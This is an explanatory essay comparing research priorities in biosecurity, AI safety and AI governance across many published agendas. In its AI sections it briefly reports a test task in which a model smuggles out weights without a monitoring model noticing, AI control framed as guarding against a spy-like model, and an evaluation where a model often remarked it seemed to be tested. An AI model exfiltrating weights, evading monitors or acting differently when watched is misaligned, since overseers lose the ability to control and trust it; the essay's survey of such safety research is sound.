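# Ranking research priorities in biosecurity, AI safety and AI governance

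## What is being ranked, and who has to choose?

Research prioritisation means deciding which questions to study first when there are too few skilled people and too little money to study them all. Researchers in every science do some of this, but it is unusually hard in biosecurity, AI safety and AI governance, because people in these fields try to prevent harms that are rare, very large or still to come. Cancer researchers can track whether deaths fall each year, but people working to prevent an engineered pandemic have almost no past cases to count, so they have to rely on models, analogies and expert judgement.

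### The three fields

Biosecurity is work to prevent, detect and withstand dangerous biological events, whether natural, accidental or deliberate. *80 questions for UK biological security* (Kemp, Aldridge and colleagues, 2021) uses the British government's broad definition, which covers invasive plants as well as biological weapons. The paper notes that several of the disciplines at its workshop use the word more narrowly. One of its questions is how new technologies and better alarm thresholds could help syndromic surveillance, which watches for clusters of symptoms rather than confirmed diagnoses, pick out unusual events sooner.

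AI safety is technical research to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. AI agents are systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, and a typical safety question is whether a monitor can reliably detect that an agent has started something its operator never authorised, in time to stop it.

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) defines AI governance as the processes and structures through which people make, implement and enforce decisions about AI. Much of that is law, economics and politics, but some of it is engineering. One open problem is whether an outsider could detect a large training run (the computation that produces a new model) from patterns of processor use, without exposing the developer's private information. A method for doing this would not by itself make any AI system safer, but it would give regulators a way to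 find out when such runs take place. Reuel and colleagues distinguish AI safety from AI governance in roughly this way.

The borders leak. Testing whether a model could help someone make a pathogen belongs to all three fields at once.

A research agenda is a set of questions that someone proposes for study, with a reason why answering them would help. Kemp and colleagues told their participants that each question had to be answerable through a realistic research design and have a factual answer that did not depend on value judgements. But question 52 on the final list is how to manage information hazards, the risks that come from spreading true information. That is too broad for a single study, and the organisers concede that people in such exercises tend to prefer general questions to specific ones.

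### Four levels of comparison

When people argue about research priorities, they may be comparing problems, agendas, questions or projects, and they often switch between them without noticing.

| Level | Example in biosecurity | Example in AI governance |
|---|---|---|
| Problem: a source of harm | Engineered pandemics | Secret development of dangerous AI models |
| Agenda: a line of attack on it | Early detection of outbreaks | Monitoring of large computing facilities |
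| Question: something with an answer | How much sequencing detects an outbreak in time? | Can outsiders detect a large training run and protect privacy? |
| Project: one team, method and budget | A grant to reanalyse published sewage data | A grant to test detection on one data centre's records |

The biosecurity column follows a real case. Infected people shed viruses into sewage, and metagenomic sequencing reads the genetic material in a sample without targeting a known virus, so in principle it can detect a pathogen that nobody has seen before. Whether it is worth the money is a very broad question. The Nucleic Acid Observatory's *Predicting virus relative abundance in wastewater* narrowed it to what fraction of the sequencing reads (the short stretches of genetic code that the machine produces) would come from the virus at a given stage of a pandemic. This fraction determines the cost,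 because if it is ten times smaller, detection takes about ten times as much sequencing.

*Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for pathogen early detection* (Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues, 2023) estimates what fraction of sewage sequencing reads come from a given virus by combining published sewage data with public-health estimates of how many people had each of 13 viruses. For SARS-CoV-2, in a week when 1% of people caught it, the expected fraction ran from one read in ten million to one in ten billion, depending on the source of the sewage data. If an alarm needs 100 matching reads by the time 1% of the population has caught the virus, the model implies that about a billion reads a week are needed at the favourable end of that range and a trillion at the other. The paper estimates an average yearly cost of roughly $19,000 for a virus like norovirus and $2.9 million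 for one like SARS-CoV-2. These figures come from a January 2024 preprint that had not yet been peer reviewed. The spread between studies matters more than the averages, and a government deciding whether to build a detection network would want it narrowed before almost anything else.

Another question from the same agenda may be a poor use of money, even if the problem it falls under tops every list, because a cheaper method already answers it. *Comparison of metagenomic and targeted methods for sequencing human pathogenic viruses* reports sequencing sewage samples to a depth of around 300 million read pairs each. Most of the reads were bacterial. The untargeted method recovered too little of the human viruses' genomes for reliable genomic surveillance and did little more than show that particular viruses were present, which qPCR, a test for a known sequence, could have done at much lower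 cost. That was worth finding out once, but it would be wasteful to run untargeted sequencing on another city's sewage just to learn whether norovirus is there. Other questions are not worth funding because nobody would act differently whatever the answer was.

A problem's rank, whether high or low, does not carry over to the questions inside it. The essay *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems* makes this point about funding, noting that a problem can attract plenty of money while a promising approach to it attracts none. Anyone who drops the problem from the list because it looks crowded will never consider that approach.

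### From a study to less harm

Research reduces harm only if someone uses the result. Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection*, which describes how the large philanthropic funder (formerly Open Philanthropy) picks its causes, gives an example from outside the three fields. Researchers reported in 2019 that turmeric in Bangladesh contained a lot of lead, and officials there acted on the finding. Later research showed roughly 30% less lead in people's blood, though other causes may have contributed. The researchers had identified a source of harm, the authorities had the power to act against it, and blood tests could show the outcome.

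The sewage research is partway along such a chain. SecureBio's *Our Research on Wastewater Sequencing Sensitivity Now in The Lancet Microbe* reports that the paper was published in a journal and that a policy report on a national detection system for the United States used its estimates. A government still has to pay for the system, the system has to raise an alarm, and officials have to respond in time. Israel provided an example of those last steps with older technology in 2013, when routine sewage monitoring found poliovirus in the town of Rahat, health authorities ran a mass oral vaccination campaign, and no child developed paralysis.

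The steps between research and its effects often fail. Kemp and colleagues warn that policymakers may not use evidence, either because they don't know about it or because they are complacent, and that researchers may explain it badly. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, made a similar point about preparedness exercises, which it said are only as useful as the arrangements for deciding who will take responsibility for the weaknesses they expose and fix them.

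In AI governance, officials sometimes have to make decisions before the relevant research is done. In October 2022, the United States restricted the sale of advanced chips to China by technical specification. Nvidia's A800 chip complied with the rules but could still perform complex AI tasks, and Reuel and colleagues recount that it sold very well in China until officials revised the rules a year later. Which chip properties matter most for training AI models is a dry question, but answering it was much more valuable because officials needed the answer.

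### Importance, tractability, neglectedness and marginal value

Most attempts to compare priorities use three criteria. Importance is how much good solving the problem would do. Tractability is how much of the problem a given increase in effort would solve. Neglectedness is how little effort others put into the problem. Coefficient Giving uses these terms. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, written to help readers decide where to put money or working time, uses "scale" and "solvability" for the first two.

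Some problems are startlingly neglected. According to Coefficient Giving, cancer causes about eight times as many deaths as tuberculosis but receives about 100 times as much research funding each year (over $80 billion, compared with $800 million). That is about a dozen times as much per death. This gap is a reason to look into tuberculosis research, but it does not prove that funding it is a better use of money, since scientists might have fewer promising leads there.

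All three criteria are meant to help estimate marginal value, the good that the next unit of money or work would do, which can differ widely from the average so far. A vaccine programme may have saved millions of lives and have no good use for another million dollars, while the first substantial funding in an empty field can pay for the most obvious undone work. That advantage shrinks as funders act on it. Philanthropists spent only about $10–15 million a year on lead poisoning before Coefficient Giving opened its lead fund in 2024. The fund deployed $42 million in its first year, so the next donor faces a less neglected problem.

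Weighting the criteria takes judgement, and experienced people change their minds about it. Over the past decade, Coefficient Giving has come to weight importance more and tractability somewhat less, because it considers tractability hard to judge in advance. A problem that looks hopeless in a field's second year may become tractable by its fifth.

### Who chooses

A philanthropic funder has the most freedom to choose. Coefficient Giving, which directed over $1 billion in 2025, can compare lead poisoning with pandemics and decline to fund either. Its staff start with a quick look at a cause, go deeper if it seems promising, and open a fund only if they expect enough good grants and can find the right person to lead it. A cause can therefore score well on all three criteria and still have to wait until they find that person.

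Governments have far more money but much less freedom to choose what to work on. The UK Government's *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026) progress report covers natural, accidental and deliberate threats, and groups the work under understanding, preventing, detecting and responding to them. Ministers are responsible for all of this work, and could hardly neglect bird flu because deliberate attacks ranked higher. Much of the money also goes into laboratories meant to last for decades, including over £1.83 billion for a network of national biosecurity centres. A separate £15 million supports innovation to fill gaps in capability. But a government can also act on research findings itself. The same report describes how officials have brought metagenomic surveillance into operation and expanded it, though it does not link that decision to any single study.

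AI companies control the models, so they can run experiments that outsiders cannot and build the results into their next system without first persuading a legislature. Because they are also racing one another, they have more reason to fund safety research that improves a product than research that would help a regulator check up on them. Outside researchers depend on the access companies grant, which is why Reuel and colleagues list third-party access to models as an open problem.

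An individual researcher has one career and a particular training, so it is usually most useful for her to compare questions, and the best question in general may be one she cannot answer. Reuel and colleagues allow for this by sorting their open problems by the reader's background. For example, they direct cryptographers to verifying training data and hardware engineers to tamper-resistant chips.

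### Lists and rankings

Many documents that people cite as statements of research priorities don't set priorities. Reuel and colleagues call their collection an incomplete catalogue, number its example questions only for reference, and take no position on which governance proposals are desirable. Some of the aims behind the questions can conflict, such as giving wide access to AI systems and keeping those systems secure. A funder with a fixed budget may have to choose between such aims, even though a catalogue can include both.

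Kemp and colleagues went further and made a selection. Their 41 participants consulted 168 other experts and produced 450 questions. In an anonymous vote, 32 of the participants marked the top tenth of the questions in each category they knew well. At a one-day workshop, 35 of them then sorted the surviving questions into gold, silver and bronze, and a final session settled on 80. The 80 are not ranked. Question 1 concerns custom DNA synthesis because the topics are in alphabetical order and bioengineering comes first. A minister with money for ten studies could use the list to rule out 370 questions, but not to choose ten of the remaining 80. The questions had to have factual answers and avoid value judgements, but this rule did not settle what the voters should value. Anyone comparing questions across the whole list has to take some view on whether the loss of native woodland matters as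 much as a small chance of a pandemic, which is not a question of fact.

Other exercises sort items into bands, which suit judgements too rough to support an exact order. A tool from the UK Health Security Agency covers 24 families of pathogens and rates the pandemic potential of each viral family as high, moderate or low, to guide investment in research (Ranger, 2025, *'Priority pathogens’ list highlights greatest risk to public health*).

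A full ranking puts every item on one scale. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues produced one for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy in *Expert Survey* (2025). They write that earlier overviews of technical AI safety, including Reuel and colleagues', did not try to rank research directions, and that without such guidance funders and newcomers may follow the most visible laboratories. That worry is fair, but an unranked catalogue has the advantage that a researcher with an uncommon skill can search it for a problem that fits, even if the average expert would rank that problem low.

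## What do AI governance and AI safety agendas put first?

Most of the well-known AI research agendas set priorities without ranking individual questions. The priorities come from decisions about what to leave out, which danger to worry about most and who is expected to do the work. To find out what comes first, readers have to look at an agenda's scope and the reasons for it.

### Governance agendas

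*AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018), a research agenda from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, divides the field into three clusters. Research on the technical landscape estimates what AI systems could do, when they could do it, and how much it would cost to make them safe. Research on AI politics studies how firms, governments and publics will compete or cooperate over AI. Research on ideal governance works out which institutions people would build if they could agree. Dafoe compares this to planning a new city, which requires knowing the price and strength of steel, managing disputes between developers and residents, and drawing a master plan.

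To explain what the field is for, he imagines that a leading laboratory concludes, a year from now, that a big push could give it superhuman abilities in areas such as cyber-operations and persuasion within 6 to 24 months. He wants research to provide what the laboratory, governments and the public would need to know by then. He concentrates on extreme risks, partly because markets are less likely to deal with them, and says he is writing for readers who already prioritize extreme stakes. He names four such risks: totalitarian rule that AI makes very hard to end, war between great powers, superhuman systems that don't share human values, and a slow erosion of values as competition forces everyone to trade what they care about for power.

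Dafoe declines to tell the whole field what to work on first, because he thinks there is a vast range of useful work and people should specialise. He still reveals some preferences by suggesting that international security may be the most important topic in AI politics and by opening the agenda with whether AI progress will be rapid and broad. He points out that studying the order in which transformative abilities will arrive is wasted effort if most of them arrive at once. This is a good reason to put the question of speed and breadth first, and it doesn't depend on how likely any particular disaster is.

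Reuel and colleagues cover the technical problems that overviews like Dafoe's mostly leave out. They arrange these open problems in a grid. One side lists what people governing AI need to be able to do, such as assess systems, get access to them, verify claims about them and secure them. The other side lists the targets of this work: data, computing hardware, models and algorithms, and systems in use. For example, the problem under verification and hardware is how to prove where a chip is and what it is computing. Two further capacities, turning goals into working procedures and monitoring the AI industry, apply to all four targets.

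One open problem is how to remove harmful material from a training dataset without pointing people to it. LAION-5B, a dataset for training image models, consists of links to pictures on the web. If its maintainers delete the links to harmful images, anyone can find those images by comparing the old and new versions.

The argument for this agenda rests on cases where officials acted before the research was done, such as the American chip rules. Watermarking, which hides a detectable signal in AI-generated content, also became popular with policymakers while it was still unclear whether existing methods could do what they wanted. These cases support the field as a whole much better than they support any one square of the grid. Reuel and colleagues leave out research that makes AI systems safer directly, and they warn against expecting technical fixes for political problems. They also note that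 hardware monitoring meant for the largest AI projects could let a government spy on ordinary users.

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, are far more willing to choose priorities. They work on technical governance at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has moved towards policy after concentrating on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend). They describe four ways the world might respond to advanced AI, rate the danger of each, and organise about 400 research questions around these four responses.

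| Scenario | What happens | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Countries build the means to stop dangerous AI projects, and eventually use them | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | The US government races to build advanced AI and control its development worldwide | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | Private companies carry on with little government intervention | High | High | Medium | Medium |
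| Threat of Sabotage | Rival states slow each other down by threatening to sabotage AI projects | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

Loss of control here means that AI systems take power from humanity to pursue goals people don't share. Lock-in means that harmful conditions, such as a worldwide dictatorship, become permanent. Barnett and Scher based the ratings on their own judgement, and conclude from them that the first job is to design the "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to shut down dangerous AI projects anywhere. This raises questions such as how governments could check that known computing facilities are not violating a halt on AI development, and what governments could control besides chips and security. Barnett and Scher mostly leave the question of how development would resume for later.

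They also argue that the ability to halt AI development is worth having even for people who doubt that AI will cause extinction, because it doesn't commit anyone to a halt and the same monitoring would help against terrorism and the spread of dangerous capabilities. This is probably their best argument, because it doesn't depend on how likely extinction is. They concede that the political will for a halt is missing and that someone could abuse an off switch to entrench authoritarian rule.

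The order of Barnett and Scher's agenda still depends heavily on the "High" rating in the loss-of-control column, and they mostly refer readers to other works for the case behind it. Someone who expects developers to learn to control their systems as they go would rate the Light-Touch world as much less dangerous, and would give higher priority to questions about improving it, such as how much governments should be able to see of private AI development. A funder who can't decide between the scenarios could start with the questions that Barnett and Scher mark as useful in all four, including how much computing power frontier systems will need and how to forecast their capabilities. Their marks for especially important work are less helpful because they cover roughly 160 projects, about 40% of the total.

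### Technical safety agendas

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, set out Google DeepMind's plan for artificial general intelligence (AGI). They have in mind a system that at least matches the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They sort the ways it could do severe harm into four areas:

- Misuse, where a person deliberately uses the system to cause harm, for example to attack critical infrastructure.
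- Misalignment, where the system knowingly acts against its developer's intent.
- Mistakes, where it causes harm unawares. An AI agent running a power grid might overload a transmission line because it had no idea the line needed maintenance.
- Structural risks, where harm comes from the way many people, organisations and AI systems interact, and changing any one of them would not have prevented it.

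The plan covers only misuse and misalignment. Shah and colleagues drop mistakes because ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and gradual release, already works well against them. They describe structural risks as a much bigger category than the others, but drop them because each one tends to need its own remedy, often a new norm or institution, which a developer is badly placed to supply. This is a sensible way for a company to choose its work, but a government that copied the list would neglect a large category of risk.

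Shah and colleagues think powerful AI could plausibly arrive by 2030, so they want measures that developers can add to today's training methods at short notice. Other approaches might offer stronger theoretical guarantees but might not be ready by then. Shah and colleagues plan to test each safeguard on current models and fix what breaks, so they also assume that capabilities won't jump without a matching increase in computing power and research effort.

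For misalignment, the first problem on their list is oversight, meaning how people can judge the work of a system more capable than they are. Their approach is to use AI to help with the judging, then train the model on the result. A second line of defence, AI control, assumes that this training has failed. It treats the model like an employee who might be a spy, and relies on monitoring and limited access to keep it from doing serious damage.

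The UK AI Security Institute is a government body, and its *Our Research Agenda* prioritises risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, risks that the most advanced AI especially worsens, and solutions that a government-backed body is best placed to deliver. The six current areas are cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence. techUK's *The UK's AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025) dates the agenda to 6 May 2025, three months after the government announced that the institute would change "Safety" to "Security" in its name and focus more on security risks.

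Much of the agenda is about measurement. The institute's cyber researchers built more than 80 automated tests but found that quick tests often miss the full extent of a model's abilities, so teams of cyber and AI specialists also probe models by hand. The researchers plan to compare how well less skilled people complete cyber tasks with an AI model and with the internet alone. For autonomous systems, the institute built 50 tasks covering the abilities a model would need to copy itself across the internet. In one of them, the model has to smuggle out a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) while completing a legitimate task, without a monitoring model detecting it. The agenda gives no details of the institute's dual-use science work, so readers can't tell how that work compares in size or urgency with the rest.

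The AI Security Institute's *How we’re addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* describes that gap as "growing fast", so the institute also pays others to look for remedies. Its Alignment Project, which planned to reopen applications in summer 2026, aims to stop AI systems from taking actions that threaten collective security even when they try to, and to design systems that don't try, according to the institute's *Our priority research areas*. A separate Challenge Fund has £5 million for AI security, including misuse and the protection of critical systems. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* reports a limit of £200,000 per project. The fund can pay for 25 projects at that limit, and grants of this size suit university teams better than large engineering programmes.

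Scientists from rival countries and companies have also tried to agree on a list of priorities. For *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) drafted a list from existing agendas, circulated it to more than 100 conference participants from 11 countries, and revised it until it reflected broad agreement. They grouped the research under assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release. They also highlighted work that competitors could share with little disadvantage to themselves, as Boeing and Airbus share information on aviation safety. Sharing such work helps rivals cooperate, but it is not necessarily the work that reduces risk the most.

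The update came out of a second meeting in May 2026. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, promoted societal resilience, which had been a subsection under control, to a fourth main area. They did so because growing numbers of incidents had shown that prevention alone was not enough. They also picked out three research priorities as critical after the past year's developments:

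- Preventing and withstanding misuse, especially cyberattacks and sexual abuse material.
- Making open-weight models safer. Anyone can download and alter these models, and Bengio and colleagues estimate that they trail the best closed ones by 3 to 12 months.
- Testing and controlling AI systems that undermine oversight.

The last of these responds to a practical problem. When the evaluation group Apollo Research tested Anthropic's Claude 4.6, the model often remarked that it seemed to be in a test. Apollo concluded that its results could not provide reliable evidence about whether the model was aligned. If this problem becomes common, other safety research will suffer too, because researchers use such tests to find out whether their methods work.

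Both versions leave out research on AI policy. This omission matters more in 2026, because Bengio and colleagues write that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents and that developers need stronger incentives to use them. They say the science on image-based abuse and child safety is comparatively mature, and that the obstacle is getting companies to adopt it. The most useful question in those areas may be how to get companies to do so, which a purely technical agenda would exclude.

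Another recent list, *AI Security Priorities* (2026), does include policy. Its 18 priority areas, chosen for importance and cost-effectiveness, range from security engineering to cooperation between governments and companies.

### How the main danger decides the first question

Much of the disagreement between these agendas comes down to which danger their authors have in mind.

| Main danger | A natural first question | An agenda that includes it |
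|---|---|---|
| Misuse | How much more can an unskilled attacker do with an AI model than with the internet alone? | AI Security Institute |
| Loss of control | How can people oversee a system more capable than they are? | Shah and colleagues |
| Racing between states or companies | What could start an AI race, and how could the participants get out of it? | Dafoe |
| Concentrated power | Would AI surveillance and persuasion make authoritarian rule more durable? | Dafoe |

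Barnett and Scher, who strongly fear loss of control, agree with Shah and colleagues that dangerous systems could arrive within a few years, but the two agendas put different things first. Barnett and Scher believe that learning to shape the goals of advanced systems may take decades, so they first want the ability to stop AI development. Shah and colleagues expect progress to be smooth enough that developers can find and fix problems along the way, so they want better oversight first. Evidence on how well safety methods hold up as models become more capable would do more to bring the two agendas together than another argument about how bad the worst outcome would be.

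None of the agendas puts concentrated power at the top of its research, although Dafoe names totalitarianism first among his four risks. Barnett and Scher rate their preferred plan worse on lock-in than on any other risk. Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind set aside structural risks, which would include much of the problem. Part of the reason may be who writes the agendas. A company or a government institute could end up holding this power, which makes it an awkward place to study how to limit it.

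People who start from everyday uses of AI rank priorities differently. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) reports a Delphi study of European AI governance. In a Delphi study, experts answer in several anonymous rounds and may revise their answers after seeing each other's reasons. These experts put transparency, fairness and trustworthiness first, ahead of safety evaluations for advanced models. They were ranking aims for governance, not research questions. The totals for two items are consistent with a panel of only 19 people, so the exact order deserves little weight. Citizen participation scored last, although several experts praised it in their written answers.

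### Work that companies would do anyway

Even people who agree about the main danger can disagree about what to fund, because companies will do some of the research without help. Dafoe advised that a question is more likely to be neglected if answering it doesn't directly add to someone's profit or power. In 2020 the AI researcher Andrew Critch applied a similar idea to whole fields of research. He scored them on how much they help prevent AI from causing a disaster at least as bad as human extinction, how neglected they are, and how much a researcher learns by working in them.

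Critch gave only 1 out of 10 for helpfulness to both preference learning, which teaches AI systems what people want, and robustness, which makes them behave reliably in unfamiliar situations. His main reason was that companies already have strong incentives to build systems that do both. He gave 8 to accountability and to interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, and 7 to computational social choice, which studies how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. Critch thought getting one AI system to do what one person wants would not be enough, because the hard problems involve many systems and institutions at once.

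Critch scored neglect separately from helpfulness, but had already lowered the helpfulness scores because of company incentives. A funder who combined the two scores would count those incentives twice.

Rohin Shah, who later became lead author of the Google DeepMind plan, disagreed with the relative ranking. He had put the chance of a catastrophic alignment failure at about 10% if nobody made a special effort for the sake of the long-term future. His estimate was that low largely because he expected companies' incentives to help. He suspected that he and Critch might agree about those incentives. If so, their main disagreement was over governance, where Shah was much more optimistic that the problems would get solved by default. On his view, alignment can still deserve priority, because a 10% chance of catastrophe is large and already takes into account what companies would do in their own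 interest.

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) partly tests Critch's prediction that companies would work on preference learning and robustness. It covers the 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, and assigns each to one category. Improving human feedback, the closest match to preference learning, had 31 papers and robustness had 10, together just over half of the total, so Critch was right about these topics. Safety in systems of many interacting AIs, the kind of problem he thought alignment researchers were missing, had no papers.

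Interpretability fits his picture less well, because he scored no area higher and it still came second with 19 papers. Outside funders therefore can't assume that companies neglect everything he considered valuable. The count also leaves out unpublished work, and companies might keep some safety research private to avoid helping competitors or showing attackers how to get around a defence. To allow for this, Delaney and colleagues also looked at what companies stand to gain in reputation, regulatory compliance and better products. They expected companies to keep neglecting multi-agent safety, safety by design (building systems that are safe from the start, for instance with formal proofs) and "model organisms" (small models that researchers make deceptive to test safety methods on).

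AI control also had no papers, but Delaney and colleagues left it off that list, and later events support that decision. By April 2025 Google DeepMind had made control its second line of defence against misalignment. Bengio and colleagues report that by 2026 the leading developers were increasingly using AI to oversee AI inside their own companies, including for safety evaluations. A topic can go from ignored to standard practice in about two years once companies need it to run their own systems, which is a reason to check any claim that a topic is neglected against recent work before funding it.

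Multi-agent safety has progressed less. Shah and colleagues note that most of the failures Critch worried about are structural risks by their definition, so the company's plan doesn't cover them. O'Brien and colleagues found that outside experts rate research on multi-agent interactions highly. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues still described managing multi-agent risks as less settled than other parts of agent safety. Critch therefore has the better record on what companies would neglect. But he didn't think neglect alone was enough to make an area a priority. He gave multi-agent reinforcement learning, which trains several AI systems together, only 2 out of 10 because he thought it would mainly be used to deploy fleets of agents that might be dangerous.

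None of this refutes Shah, because a count of papers measures what companies work on, not how much risk remains afterwards. The human feedback category also mixes two kinds of research with very different commercial value. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, began as a safety technique but also makes chatbots more useful, so companies would fund it anyway. In debate, two AI systems criticise each other's reasoning in front of a human judge. It is meant for problems too hard for people to check alone, and Delaney and colleagues judged it too undeveloped to help with current products. Debate is much closer to the problem that worried Shah, and as with crowded problems in general, the number of papers in the category doesn't settle the case for it.

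## What do biosecurity agendas put first?

The main biosecurity agendas cover much the same defences, which makes them easier to compare than the AI agendas. Each defence acts at one stage of a biological disaster: before anyone has a dangerous pathogen, when it begins to spread, as it passes between people, or once it is inside the body. The agendas differ mostly in which stage they put first.

### Four families of work

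Work on preventing misuse tries to keep dangerous pathogens out of the wrong hands. One method is DNA synthesis screening, in which companies that sell custom DNA to laboratories check orders for dangerous sequences and verify who the customer is. In *Delay, Detect, Defend*, the MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt (2022) reports that members of the industry's screening group supply about 80% of the world market. They screen voluntarily, and because their software is notorious for false alarms, they have to pay experts to review doubtful orders. Misuse prevention also includes safeguards on AI tools, such as filters that stop a model from helping with biological weapons and limits on who can use the most capable systems.

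Early detection aims to notice an outbreak while it is still small. Esvelt favours metagenomic sequencing of sewage at airports, and possibly of their air filters. He reasons that every pandemic grows exponentially, so software could flag any sequence whose share keeps rising. That would catch even an infection that spreads for years before people fall ill, as HIV did. He thinks a system covering all 328 American ports of entry would cost under $1 billion a year. His reasoning is a good argument that such a system would eventually detect a pandemic, but Grimm and colleagues' estimates vary too widely to show how soon.

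Blocking transmission means stopping any pathogen from spreading between people. Respirators protect the wearer, while filters and disinfectant vapours clean the air for everyone in a room. Far-UVC, ultraviolet light with a wavelength of about 200 to 230 nanometres, could also clean the air continuously. It inactivates viruses and bacteria, but proteins absorb it so strongly that it doesn't get past the outermost layer of the skin or eyes.

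By Esvelt's figures, each 1–2 millijoules of this light per square centimetre removes about 90% of infectious pathogens, so twice that dose removes about 99%. When he wrote, an American workplace-safety body recommended that skin receive no more than 478 millijoules a day. Over eight hours that is about 1 millijoule a minute, enough to remove 90% of airborne pathogens every minute or two. Two people talking can infect each other faster than that. To protect them, Esvelt would like either about 1 millijoule a second, which is 60 times the limit over a working day, or lamps that switch on only when someone speaks or coughs.

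The most urgent research question about far-UVC is how much long-term exposure is safe for people. Researchers also need to find out whether it prevents infections in practice. Esvelt proposes installing lamps at many sites of the same organisation, switching them on at a randomly chosen half, and testing the occupants for infections over a year.

The American pandemic plan of 2021 would have put more than two-thirds of its money into biomedicine, such as vaccines and treatments. Like the G7 countries, it aimed to have a vaccine within 100 days of sequencing a new virus. Even that may be too slow. Esvelt points out that 100 days after scientists in South Africa sequenced the omicron variant of SARS-CoV-2, it had infected a quarter of the United States and as much as half of Europe.

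### The order in four agendas

Esvelt puts delay first. He wants governments to slow the spread of dangerous knowledge and materials while they build detection and defence. He believes that no country could reliably contain a pandemic virus released deliberately in several places, and he expects that within about a decade tens of thousands of people will be able to cause a pandemic. His main proposals are universal DNA screening, liability insurance for catastrophic accidents and misuse, and a treaty against experiments that would identify pandemic-capable viruses.

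Delay only helps if someone uses the time, and most of the research Esvelt asks for is on defence. He wants respirators comfortable and reliable enough for essential workers to wear through a very deadly pandemic. By his count, these workers, who keep food, water, power, policing and health care going, make up about 10% of the American population. He thinks governments could stockpile equipment for one person in seven, at less than $300 per person. Esvelt co-founded organisations that work on sewage sequencing and DNA screening, so he knows both subjects well but also has a stake in them. He says governments would give up nothing for the delay, which is only true if the experiments he wants to stop would have taught them little.

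Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* (2026) lists four core categories for biosecurity funding: suppressing transmission, safeguards and governance for risky technology, policy and advocacy, and bringing people into the field. The funder expects to direct more than $100 million to biosecurity this year. In announcing the call, Coefficient Giving (2026) says it wants to spend more and faster because AI could make biological weapons easier to develop and biotechnology could create new dangers such as mirror bacteria (hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules).

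If a pathogen were present throughout the environment, people would need enormous quantities of protective equipment quickly. The example projects therefore include an air cleaner that uses household textiles instead of purpose-made filters, and a very cheap device for measuring the particles inside a respirator.

Coefficient Giving doesn't rank the four core categories in its call, but it says it is much less likely to fund certain other work, including metagenomic detection, rapid diagnostics, far-UVC and treatments that work on any pathogen. This looks odd given *The four pillars*, a blog post by Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who leads the funder's biosecurity work. His pillars are protective equipment, physical barriers and sterilisation, early warning, and rapid medical countermeasures, and the last two fall outside the call's core categories.

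The call doesn't explain the difference, but one likely reason detection ranks low is that somebody else should pay for it. The call's policy examples include advocacy for sustained government funding of detection systems. A philanthropist can get more from a small grant that persuades a government to build a network than from paying for part of the network. Far-UVC's place is harder to explain this way. Cost may have counted against it, since Esvelt put the price of existing lamps at $10,000–20,000 a year for every 100 square metres.

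The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that also works on biological threats, runs a forum of more than 25 experts on the overlap between AI and the life sciences. NTI's *AIxBio Global Forum* describes the group's evolving research agenda as a map of open questions. The agenda's priorities come mainly from which topics it covers. NTI earlier convened a discussion on protecting language models, biological design tools and automated science from misuse, a scope that excludes respirators and vaccines.

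NTI's horizon scans give a better idea of what needs attention now. For the first scan of 2026, *AIxBio Horizon Scan Winter 2025-2026*, Teran (2026) consulted 21 experts in academia, industry and policy. They disagreed about whether progress in biological AI depends more on new data or on better algorithms. The answer affects policy. If data is the bottleneck, restricting a few sensitive datasets could hold back dangerous uses. But if better algorithms can make up for missing data, the restrictions would burden honest researchers for little gain. Coefficient Giving's call invites a study of this question.

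The second scan, *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (Teran, 2026), reports that several experts want governments and companies to decide how much risk they will tolerate before relying further on evaluations. Developers keep measuring what their models can do, but without an agreed limit, no one is committed to acting on a worrying result. This is the most persuasive priority in either scan because it would make existing evaluation research more useful. The experts also expect that within two to five years, laboratory systems will design, test and retrain in continuous automated cycles, and Teran warns that the resulting gains in capability could be hard to reverse.

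The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a private American group, has the broadest agenda. Its report *The Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2021) aims to end the era of pandemic threats by 2030. *The Case for a Pandemic Moonshot*, a New Atlantis article by the Commission's co-chair and executive director, describes a programme with fifteen technology priorities that covers threats from any source. The Commission puts the cost of the most ambitious version at about $10 billion a year.

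In July 2026 the Commission added AI as a sixteenth priority. Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives several reasons:

- People with modest scientific backgrounds wrote significantly stronger plans for acquiring biological weapons when they had a frontier AI model.
- Researchers showed in late 2025 that AI tools could redesign dangerous proteins so that most commercial DNA screening programs missed them.
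- No federal rule requires developers to assess biological risk before they release a model.
- AI could also strengthen the other fifteen priorities, for example by spotting unusual patterns of disease.

The evidence on planning needs careful reading, because someone who can plan how to make a pathogen may not be able to make it. Teran reports mixed early results from studies of whether language models help non-experts with laboratory work. Those studies are better evidence of the danger than another written test would be, so they should be funded first. The evidence on DNA screening is more immediately useful because it bears on a proposed law. In February 2026 two American senators introduced a bill to make screening compulsory, and according to Teran, analysts have warned that it relies on matching orders to known sequences. Researchers still need to find a way to screen for what a sequence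 would do, even when it resembles no known sequence.

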